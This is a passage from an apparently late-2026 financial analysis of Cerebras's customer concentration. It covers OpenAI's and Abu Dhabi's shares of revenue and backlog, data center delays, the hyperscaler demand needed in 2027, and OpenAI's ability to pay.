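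Delays may explain part of the fall in Abu Dhabi's spending. Bob Komin, Cerebras's chief financial officer, told analysts in August that some hardware customers were having trouble opening new data centers on schedule, according to Zhitong Finance. He didn't name them, but MBZUAI and G42 have bought most of the hardware Cerebras has sold. If their data centers were late, their share of revenue could rise again when the machines ship.

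Cloud revenue growth depends even more on OpenAI. Cloud revenue rose from $82.8 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $141.9 million in the third. If OpenAI bought only cloud services, it accounted for about 93% of that increase, while all other customers' cloud spending rose from $65.9 million to about $70.2 million.

Since early 2026, Cerebras's shift from one-time hardware sales to recurring cloud contracts has come almost entirely from one contract. Over a full year, cloud revenue from customers other than OpenAI grew about 80%, so it is fair for 24/7 Wall St. to describe the shift over that period as a structural change that management had been engineering.

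OpenAI was still paying most of its Cerebras bills by reducing what Cerebras owed it on a loan. Cerebras's second-quarter revenue from OpenAI was about $58 million, or roughly $74 million before the warrant deduction. The loan balance fell by $64.7 million that quarter, to $918.2 million, and Cerebras reported no cash repayments.

To meet demand for its cloud, Cerebras also rented back some systems it had sold to customers. Komin said the expense lowered core gross margin by about five percentage points in the second quarter, which works out to roughly $10 million. The owners were probably G42 or MBZUAI, given how much of the hardware they had bought. If so, Cerebras relied on Abu Dhabi for computing capacity as well as revenue. In that case, it may also have used machines owned by its earlier main customers to serve its new main customer.

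### Why the Herfindahl index fell

With MBZUAI and G42 counted as one buyer, and before adding small customers, the Herfindahl index fell by more than half over the year:

Third quarter of 2025: 84² = 7,056

Third quarter of 2026: 45² + 34² = 2,025 + 1,156 = 3,181

The 2025 score is equivalent to having about 1.4 equal-sized customers, and the 2026 score to about 3.1. Customers that each made up less than 10% of revenue could add at most about 140 points in 2025 and 200 in 2026. Counting MBZUAI and G42 separately lowers the scores to 5,096 in 2025 and 2,649 in 2026, but the decline is nearly as steep.

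OpenAI's arrival was the largest cause of the fall in the index. Adding its $71.7 million to the 2025 quarter, with everyone else's spending unchanged, would have lowered the index to about 4,220, or 73% of the way to its 2026 level. Removing OpenAI from the 2026 quarter would raise the index only to about 4,650, reversing 38% of the fall. The two estimates differ because a new customer lowers the index most when one buyer dominates, and they average a little over half. Growth among small customers explains most of the rest, and lower spending in Abu Dhabi explains a small part.

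The hyperscalers contributed little or nothing to the fall in the index. None of their services on Cerebras chips had launched by the end of September. AWS may have paid for some early equipment, but if it accounted for less than 10% of Cerebras's revenue, it spent less than $21 million, which would explain at most about a sixth of the fall.

The accounting adjustments make Cerebras's revenue look slightly less concentrated among a few customers than it is. Cerebras publishes customer percentages only for GAAP revenue, but customers' shares of core revenue can be roughly estimated.

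Suppose that the hardware part of the warrant deduction relates to Abu Dhabi's purchases, and that the cloud part and the reimbursed costs relate to OpenAI. The first assumption is reasonable because the hardware deduction jumped from about $1 million in the first quarter to $28 million in the second, when G42 received its latest warrant. The third-quarter shares then change as follows:

| | GAAP revenue | Share | Core revenue (estimate) | Share |
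|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBZUAI and G42 | $94.9 million | 45% | $112 million | 49% |
| OpenAI | $71.7 million | 34% | $75 million | 32% |
| Everyone else | $44.3 million | 21% | $44 million | 19% |

Based on core revenue, the index is about 3,400, a little above the GAAP figure. Cerebras had no customer warrants or reimbursed costs in the third quarter of 2025, so the index for that quarter is the same on either measure. The index fell on both measures, but Abu Dhabi still supplied nearly half of core revenue.

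### The smaller customers

Customers other than OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi buyers spent about $12 million in the first quarter of 2025, $33 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $44 million in the third quarter of 2026. By then they were spending about three times as much as G42, which once supplied most of Cerebras's revenue.

Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* described the smaller customers of 2025 as a fragmented group of businesses, governments and cloud companies, none of them big enough to reduce Cerebras's reliance on Abu Dhabi. Each was probably still too small to do so in 2026, but together they noticeably changed the index.

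Writing software is one of the main uses of Cerebras's cloud. In the second quarter Cerebras signed cloud agreements with Cognition, which makes an AI agent for programmers; Lovable, a European company whose product builds applications from written descriptions; and Figma, which makes design software. Feldman explained the demand by saying that nobody who programs with AI is happy with slow tokens.

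Other customers use Cerebras for agents that carry out business tasks. They include the payments company Block, the drugmaker GSK and AlphaSense, which sells a research service to investors and businesses. The security company CrowdStrike works with Cerebras on a system that uses language models to inspect network traffic as it passes. Slower chips would struggle to do this without a delay that users notice.

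Cerebras has not published the value of any of these contracts. The best clue is Feldman's remark in August that the company had signed six deals "worth over $30 million" in the second quarter with customers other than OpenAI and the hyperscalers. It is unclear whether he meant that each deal was worth that much or all six together.

If each deal was worth $30 million and lasted three years, the six would bring in $15 million a quarter, about a third of what all the smaller customers spent in the third quarter. If $30 million was the total for all six, they would add only $2.5 million a quarter. Zhitong Finance's summary suggests that each deal exceeded $30 million, and a chief executive seems more likely to highlight that figure.

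Komin said in August that several hardware deals with new customers were at a late stage and could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A $200 million order delivered in a single quarter would almost match Cerebras's third-quarter revenue. It would make revenue for that quarter look well diversified, but this would not last unless the customer kept buying.

Feldman also expects smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI hardware to become an important part of Cerebras's business in 2027. He said these companies had relied heavily on Nvidia and that some now wanted a second supplier. Selling to them could spread Cerebras's sales over more buyers, but many depend on outside financing and may be less reliable customers than hyperscalers.

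### OpenAI's place in the backlog

Cerebras's backlog has grown slowly. The last column below estimates new contracts, as before, by adding each quarter's revenue to the increase in backlog.

| Quarter end | Backlog | Revenue in the quarter | Estimated new contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $24.6 billion | – | – |
| March 2026 | $25.0 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| June 2026 | $25.4 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
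| September 2026 | $26.1 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.9 billion |

Cerebras signed about $2.1 billion of new business in nine months. That is more than double the core revenue it expected for 2026, but only about a tenth of the OpenAI contract. Some of the new business came from OpenAI, which expanded its agreement in the third quarter.

Cerebras says only that a "significant amount" of the backlog relates to OpenAI, and Feldman used similar language in November, according to Wheatley. If the contract's full announced value of $20 billion was in the backlog at the start, and Cerebras had earned about $0.15 billion of it by September, OpenAI accounted for 76% of the $26.1 billion backlog.

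OpenAI's true share of the backlog could be a little lower or much higher. Accountants normally subtract the value of a customer's warrant from the contract price, which could reduce OpenAI's share to about 70%. But Cerebras valued the OpenAI contract at "more than" $20 billion, and Komin told analysts that one of the largest technology deals ever had generated a backlog of over $25 billion. Taken literally, his remark would mean that nearly all of the backlog came from OpenAI. He may have been speaking loosely, since MBZUAI, G42 and the smaller customers also have contracts.

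Cerebras's backlog is more concentrated than its current revenue. If OpenAI accounts for 76% of the backlog, its share alone would produce a Herfindahl score of almost 5,800, compared with 3,181 for third-quarter revenue. If its share is 70%, the score would still be 4,900. The backlog is probably less concentrated than revenue was in 2025, when Abu Dhabi supplied 86%.

The backlog also understates OpenAI's share of eventual revenue because it excludes the data center costs that OpenAI will reimburse on 500 of its 750 megawatts. At the contract's average price, the computing charges on those 500 megawatts would be about $13.3 billion. If reimbursements were, for illustration, a fifth of that, OpenAI would pay Cerebras another $2.7 billion outside the backlog. In the third quarter, reimbursed costs made up 23% of Cerebras's revenue from OpenAI.

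In dollars, the timetable that Cerebras gave for the backlog in March 2026 works out as follows:

| Period | Share of backlog | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 to March 2028 | 16% | $4.0 billion |
| April 2028 to March 2030 | 45% | $11.3 billion |
| After March 2030 | 39% | $9.8 billion |

OpenAI probably accounts for a larger share of the later amounts than of the first $4.0 billion, because smaller customers tend to sign shorter contracts and OpenAI's last deliveries are not due until 2028. By 2030, OpenAI could account for almost all that remains of the current backlog.

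Customers had paid or been billed in advance for very little of the backlog. Deferred revenue, the accounting term for such amounts, stood at $418.3 million in June, or 1.6% of the backlog. Up to $38.6 million of that came from the interest entry on OpenAI's loan, an entry for which Cerebras received no cash. The rest of the backlog depends on Cerebras delivering computing and on customers, above all OpenAI, being able to pay.

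Contracts in Cerebras's backlog at the end of 2025, signed before its first agreement with a hyperscaler, could nevertheless supply most of the revenue it forecasts for 2026 and 2027, provided it delivers on time. Cerebras then expected to earn 15% of that backlog, about $3.7 billion, during those two years, according to Claw Times, which cites CNBC. Its November forecasts imply core revenue of about $3.8 billion over the same period, though the figures are not fully comparable because core revenue excludes reimbursed costs.

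OpenAI's order will also take up much of Cerebras's data center capacity. In November Cerebras had secured 700 megawatts for delivery by the end of 2027, slightly less than the 750 megawatts OpenAI has ordered through 2028. OpenAI can house some of the machines in its own buildings, which would free up capacity. Otherwise, Cerebras needs more sites before it can take on many other large cloud customers.

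Wheatley inferred from OpenAI's large share of the backlog that other customers don't have to wait so long for their orders. That may be true of companies that buy machines and have buildings ready for them, but it is less likely for cloud customers, who need the same scarce data center space as OpenAI.

### Feldman's answer on concentration

In August, when an analyst asked about customer concentration, Feldman replied that investors had raised similar worries at every stage. He said they complained in 2021 that Cerebras had only government customers, and later that it had only one sovereign customer. After OpenAI signed, they worried that it had no hyperscaler. Each time, he said, Cerebras had used its latest success to win the next kind of customer. He expected OpenAI's share of revenue to decline over time but remain important in 2027.

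He is right that Cerebras has kept finding new large buyers, and the fall in the index shows that this can spread its revenue more widely. But Cerebras has also come to depend on each new buyer. G42 supplied 83% of revenue in 2023, MBZUAI supplied 62% in 2025, and OpenAI now dominates the backlog.

OpenAI's share of Cerebras's revenue will probably rise before it falls. Once all its committed capacity is running, OpenAI should be paying about 17 times as much per quarter as it did in the third quarter of 2026. To keep their share from shrinking, the smaller customers and any hyperscalers would together have to raise their spending from $44 million to about $770 million a quarter.

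## Late 2026: delivery delays, and what the hyperscalers would have to buy in 2027

In November 2026 Cerebras disclosed that it was late in delivering OpenAI's first batch of computing. It had the chips but too few data centers to put them in. The delay could let OpenAI out of part of its order, and it leaves other cloud customers waiting for the same space. That limits how quickly sales to the hyperscalers could reduce Cerebras's reliance on OpenAI.

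### Late deliveries to OpenAI

Feldman said the first tranche had fallen behind schedule because contracts for data center capacity were delayed, according to Sina Finance. On October 1, OpenAI began to accrue service credits, which reduce a customer's bill to make up for late or poor service. Cerebras gave that date before any adjustment for excused delays, for which it doesn't have to compensate OpenAI, so it may end up owing less.

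Either company can cancel a tranche that is more than 90 days late. Cerebras expects less than 5% of OpenAI's committed capacity to be open to cancellation in 2026. Five percent of 750 megawatts is 37.5 megawatts, worth about $1.0 billion over its full term at the contract's average price, or $250 million to $333 million a year.

That is a small part of the contract but about as much as OpenAI was using, since its third-quarter payments correspond to roughly 34 to 45 megawatts at the same price. The 5% figure covers only 2026, and OpenAI could also cancel the much larger deliveries due in 2027 and 2028 if Cerebras is late with them.

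The 90 days may run out at the very end of December if the credits started when the tranche was due. Cerebras planned to begin adding capacity that month, so whether OpenAI gains the right could depend on a difference of a few weeks.

OpenAI had little reason to cancel for lack of demand. Use of its GPT-5.6 model in Ultrafast, a very fast mode that runs on Cerebras machines, had exceeded all expectations, according to ServerNews. Cerebras did not have enough capacity for a full launch of Ultrafast, including for OpenAI's newer Astra model, which it was technically able to run. OpenAI would probably rather have its machines late than not at all, unless it needed to save money.

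Cerebras can cancel late tranches too. It could then offer the space to other customers, perhaps at a higher price, and become less dependent on OpenAI. But Cerebras is unlikely to do this, because it would shrink the backlog and annoy OpenAI, which accounts for most of it.

### The shortage of buildings

Feldman blamed the delays on a lack of land and power, not chips. He had made the same point in June, calling it "a grand irony" that buildings had become the limiting factor (Dina, 2026, *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites*). Cerebras's shares fell about 10% after those results, even though revenue had nearly doubled.

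Cerebras's production plans support the explanation. In August Cerebras said its manufacturing capacity would grow more than tenfold during 2026, while its forecast implied that core revenue would not quite double. In November Feldman was also looking for more hardware customers, and Cerebras would have trouble selling them machines if it were short of chips.

Renting space and machines from others has been an expensive stopgap. Quartz (2026) reported that Komin expected it to cut the gross margin on core cloud and other services by 10 to 15 percentage points for the rest of 2026. On third-quarter core cloud revenue of $145 million, that would reduce gross profit by $15 million to $22 million.

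Cerebras had 600 megawatts of data center capacity under contract in August and planned for 700 megawatts by November. It expected most of this to be running by mid-2027. These are some of the sites:

| Location | Capacity | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|
| Columbiana, Alabama | 40 megawatts | under development, May 2026 |
| Saskatchewan, Canada | part of a 300-megawatt site | Cerebras signed as a tenant, March 2026 |
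| Manitoba, Canada | not given | planned, March 2026 |
| Finland | 165 megawatts | announced before November 2026 |
| France and Norway | not given | due within months, November 2026 |
| São Paulo, Brazil | not given | contract nearly complete, November 2026 |

More than 75% of the planned capacity, or at least 525 megawatts, will be outside the United States. ServerNews attributes this to political conditions that have made American data centers harder to build. Looking abroad gives Cerebras more possible sites, but it still has to compete for them. Baxtel (2026) expected CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, to lease part of the same Bell Canada site in Saskatchewan as Cerebras.

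The Alabama lease shows the risk of building for one customer. *Cerebras Secures 40MW at Digi Power X Alabama Facility* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that the lease is worth $1.1 billion over ten years, or $110 million a year. Under its present terms, OpenAI can keep a tranche for no more than five years. If Cerebras used the whole site for OpenAI and OpenAI left after five years, Cerebras would still owe about $550 million for the other five. It therefore needs other cloud customers eventually, even if OpenAI takes everything Cerebras can build in 2027.

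Building at this pace is also expensive. Feldman said in November that Cerebras was evaluating its financing options, according to Wheatley, although it had raised about $6.2 billion from its listing six months earlier.

### OpenAI and new cloud customers compete for machines

When OpenAI and Cerebras announced their deal, they said Cerebras would host the computing, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). OpenAI's order therefore takes up space that Cerebras could otherwise offer to companies such as Cognition and Lovable.

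If Cerebras delivers OpenAI's 750 megawatts in equal yearly amounts from 2026 to 2028, OpenAI would have 500 megawatts by the end of 2027, leaving 200 of the planned 700 for other customers. At OpenAI's average price, those 200 megawatts would bring in $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion a year, but only half of that would count toward 2027 revenue if they came online in mid-2027.

Other customers might get less than this. While OpenAI's tranche is late, each megawatt Cerebras gives to a new customer could lengthen the delay, add to the service credits and bring OpenAI closer to being able to cancel. A somewhat higher price from the new customer might not make up for that. The contract gives Cerebras a financial reason to serve its largest cloud customer first, even though it aims to diversify.

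Hardware sales are one way around the problem, because the buyer provides the building. Cerebras's fourth-quarter forecast already seems to rely on them. Core revenue was about $632 million in the first nine months of 2026, so the midpoint of the full-year forecast implies about $318 million for the fourth quarter. If cloud revenue stays near $145 million, as Cerebras expects, hardware would have to bring in about $173 million, twice as much as in the third quarter.

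Hosting in a hyperscaler's own buildings, as AWS and Oracle plan, has the same advantage even if the hyperscaler doesn't buy the machines. These companies have far more land and power than Cerebras, and they can put a few racks into existing sites. Access to those sites may be the most valuable thing they offer Cerebras in 2027. Even a modest hyperscaler order would add revenue without taking capacity from OpenAI.

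The buyer's building can also be late, of course, as some of Cerebras's hardware customers found in 2026.

### How much other customers would have to buy

Cerebras expects its revenue to roughly triple in 2027, and analysts broadly agree. *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* (Prior, 2026) puts their average forecast at about $3 billion. The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast, of what it would take to keep OpenAI's share of revenue below half if Cerebras meets its target.

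$950 million (2026 core revenue) × 3 = $2,850 million

$2,850 million ÷ 2 = $1,425 million (the least that other customers must supply)

$139.2 million (their third-quarter revenue) × 4 = $557 million

$1,425 million − $557 million = $868 million

Customers other than OpenAI would therefore have to spend more than two and a half times their current annual rate in 2027, an increase of about $870 million.

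This sum mixes two measures, since the target is in core revenue and the $557 million is GAAP revenue. The second row of the table corrects for that, using the earlier rough estimates of core revenue by customer. Each of the other rows changes one assumption in the original sum.

| Assumption changed | Other customers' annual spending | Gap to half of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | $557 million | $868 million |
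| Use core revenue for other customers | $624 million | $801 million |
| MBZUAI and G42 halve their spending | $367 million | $1,058 million |
| Smaller customers double their spending | $734 million | $691 million |
| Cerebras's revenue doubles instead of tripling | $557 million | $393 million |

The Abu Dhabi buyers' orders matter more than the mismatch between GAAP and core revenue. If MBZUAI and G42 halved their orders, the hyperscalers would have to make up another $190 million before they reduced OpenAI's share at all. A large new order from MBZUAI could close the gap without any hyperscaler purchases, but Cerebras would depend on OpenAI and Abu Dhabi as much as before.

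Slower growth would narrow the gap because the shortfall would fall mainly on OpenAI. At the contract's average price, OpenAI's spending would reach half of the $2.85 billion target if it used an average of about 160 to 214 megawatts over 2027. That is four or five times what it was using in the third quarter of 2026, but well within its order. Further delays would keep OpenAI's share down by reducing Cerebras's revenue, which is not how investors want the company to diversify.

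Keeping OpenAI's share below half is also a lenient test. For that share to stay at its third-quarter level of 34%, other customers would have to spend about $1.9 billion in 2027, about $1.3 billion above their current rate.

Split evenly among AWS, Oracle and Microsoft, the $870 million is $290 million each, which all three could easily afford. Timing is a bigger obstacle, because their services start at different times in the year. If nearly all the revenue arrived in the second half, the three together would need to spend about $435 million a quarter, twice Cerebras's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

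### Why the hyperscalers might buy that much

The hyperscalers reach businesses that would never sign a multi-year contract with a young chip company. A bank that already runs its software on AWS could try a faster model through Bedrock and stop the next day. Cerebras would need only a small part of the hyperscalers' cloud business. For Oracle, $290 million would be about 1% of cloud infrastructure revenue, which was running at nearly $30 billion a year. Oracle would have to collect more than $290 million from its customers to make a margin.

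Demand for fast inference looks real. OpenAI wanted more Ultrafast capacity than Cerebras could supply. In June Cerebras forecast 2026 core revenue of $855 million to $865 million, and by November it had raised that forecast by about 10%, despite a shortage of buildings. If programmers will pay more for quick answers from OpenAI, some will probably pay more for them from Amazon and Microsoft too.

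A shortage of GPUs could also send buyers to Cerebras. Feldman says long waits and higher prices are already doing this. He has an interest in saying so, but the argument makes sense for a hyperscaler that has power available and can't get enough Nvidia chips to use it.

The agreement with Nvidia helps here because a hyperscaler can add Cerebras hardware to GPUs it already owns and perhaps produce more tokens from a limited supply of both. Cerebras's KVPortal software moves the stored results of the first phase of inference between the two companies' machines (Peddie, 2026, *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job*). Prior suggests that Nvidia would rather keep half of an AI agent's inference work than lose all of it to a rival. If so, Nvidia's sales staff will have less reason to steer cloud companies away from Cerebras. However, as far as outsiders can tell, Nvidia has not promised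 Cerebras any revenue. The companies did not disclose financial terms (The News International, 2026, *NVIDIA and Cerebras team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents*).

### Why they might not

All three hyperscalers can get AI hardware elsewhere, and Amazon has the clearest alternative. Amazon unveiled Trainium3SR, its own inference chip that competes with Cerebras's, on the day Nvidia and Cerebras announced their agreement. If the new chip can do Cerebras's part of the work, AWS could run the whole service on its own hardware without paying Cerebras.

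AWS may still want Cerebras for its fastest service, but most customers could choose a chip that is half as fast and much cheaper, because few tasks need thousands of tokens a second. Amazon would then still offer Cerebras, but devote only a small share of its spending to it.

Oracle has at least as many choices among its other suppliers, and little reason to favor Cerebras unless its customers ask for it.

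None of the three hyperscalers has disclosed a minimum purchase. Contracts without large minimums suit a hyperscaler that wants to test demand first, and a careful test could take most of 2027.

For 2027 the skeptics have the better case. Cerebras's revenue from the hyperscalers would have to rise from little or nothing to $870 million in a year when their services are just starting, and Cerebras has published no commitment that would cover even part of that. Later years are harder to judge, because the hyperscalers have the money and buildings to expand quickly if the services sell.

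Other buyers could close more of the gap in the meantime. Komin's late-stage hardware deals with new customers could each be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so three or four of them might add as much revenue in 2027 as AWS, Oracle and Microsoft combined. These deals also wouldn't need Cerebras's scarce data center space.

### The claim that the wafers wear out

Culper Research, a short seller, claims that Cerebras's wafers fail after about two years of use, which it says could threaten the whole business. ServerNews reported the claim in November and noted that Culper had bet against Cerebras's shares.

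If the claim were true, it would cost Cerebras most in its own cloud. OpenAI's tranches last three or four years, so Cerebras would have to replace each wafer at least once at its own expense. A machine that lasts two years instead of four costs twice as much per year of use. Hyperscalers that bought machines outright would bear this cost and would probably demand a lower price or a long warranty.

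ServerNews doesn't report a response from Cerebras to the claim. It does report that Feldman attributed the low hardware margin to expanding production, not to poor yield. Yield is the proportion of wafers that work when they leave the factory, so his explanation doesn't address how long they last afterward.

There is little outside evidence for or against the claim. G42 ordered its first cluster in the third quarter of 2023, so some Cerebras machines have been in use long enough to test it. But those were older CS-2 or early CS-3 systems, and G42 has published no failure rates. The Abu Dhabi buyers still spent about $95 million with Cerebras in the third quarter of 2026, which would be odd if most of their machines were breaking down. Nvidia announced its agreement with Cerebras after the claim appeared, and it presumably looked at the hardware first.

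Culper's claim therefore deserves caution but not dismissal. Heavy spending on replacement wafers should eventually hold down Cerebras's gross margin, which the company expects to rise from 41% in the third quarter to 48% in the fourth. If the margin doesn't improve once the new data centers are running, the claim would be more believable, although other costs could also be responsible.

### Whether hyperscaler demand would be independent of OpenAI

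If a hyperscaler served OpenAI's models on Cerebras machines, its orders from Cerebras would depend on demand for those models. Suppose OpenAI directly supplies 45% of Cerebras's revenue and the hyperscalers supply 20%, half of it for serving OpenAI's models. Then 55% of Cerebras's revenue would depend on demand for OpenAI's models.

AWS looks the most independent of the three because it plans to run open-source models and Amazon's own Nova models. Those plans could change, since OpenAI is also a large AWS customer.

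For Microsoft the answer is unknown, because neither company has said which models it will run on Cerebras.

Oracle has named no models either, but it depends heavily on OpenAI. The credit rating agency S&P estimated earlier in 2026 that OpenAI accounted for roughly half of Oracle's backlog, which has since grown to $664 billion, according to Prior. If OpenAI cut its spending, Oracle would have less money for new hardware and might have spare capacity to fill before it bought more. Cerebras could therefore lose orders from Oracle because of trouble at OpenAI, even if no OpenAI model ever ran on Oracle's Cerebras machines.

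### Whether OpenAI can pay

On December 3, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running nearly 20% below its target for the fourth quarter. Cerebras's shares fell almost 18% the next day, to $105.36, and Oracle's fell more than 9%, as Prior recounts. Cerebras lost roughly $5 billion in market value, more than it had gained in late trading when it announced the Microsoft deal. Investors evidently did not think the hyperscalers could make up for a weaker OpenAI.

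OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as in September. The Cerebras bill alone would be easy for OpenAI to pay, since even with all 750 megawatts running it would be only 10% to 13% of that revenue. In 2027 the bill would probably be much lower, because half of Cerebras's target is less than 3% of OpenAI's revenue.

The doubt arises from OpenAI's other purchase commitments. In January, SiliconANGLE (2026) compared OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion with its $600 billion of cloud contracts with Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has pointed out that the deals are spread over time. Even over ten years, $600 billion would average $60 billion a year, so the cloud contracts alone would exceed OpenAI's current revenue. To pay for them, OpenAI needs rapid revenue growth or continued loans and investment,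 and a quarter without growth makes both less certain.

The loan protects Cerebras for a while. If OpenAI keeps paying its bills out of the loan balance, which was $918 million at the end of June, the remainder could cover about half of a $1.4 billion bill in 2027. Cerebras could then go well into that year before it needed much cash from OpenAI.

If OpenAI had to save money, cancelling any tranche that was late enough to cancel would be an obvious first step. In November strong demand made cancellation seem unlikely. OpenAI's missed revenue target makes it somewhat more plausible, and gives Cerebras another reason to open its new data centers on schedule.
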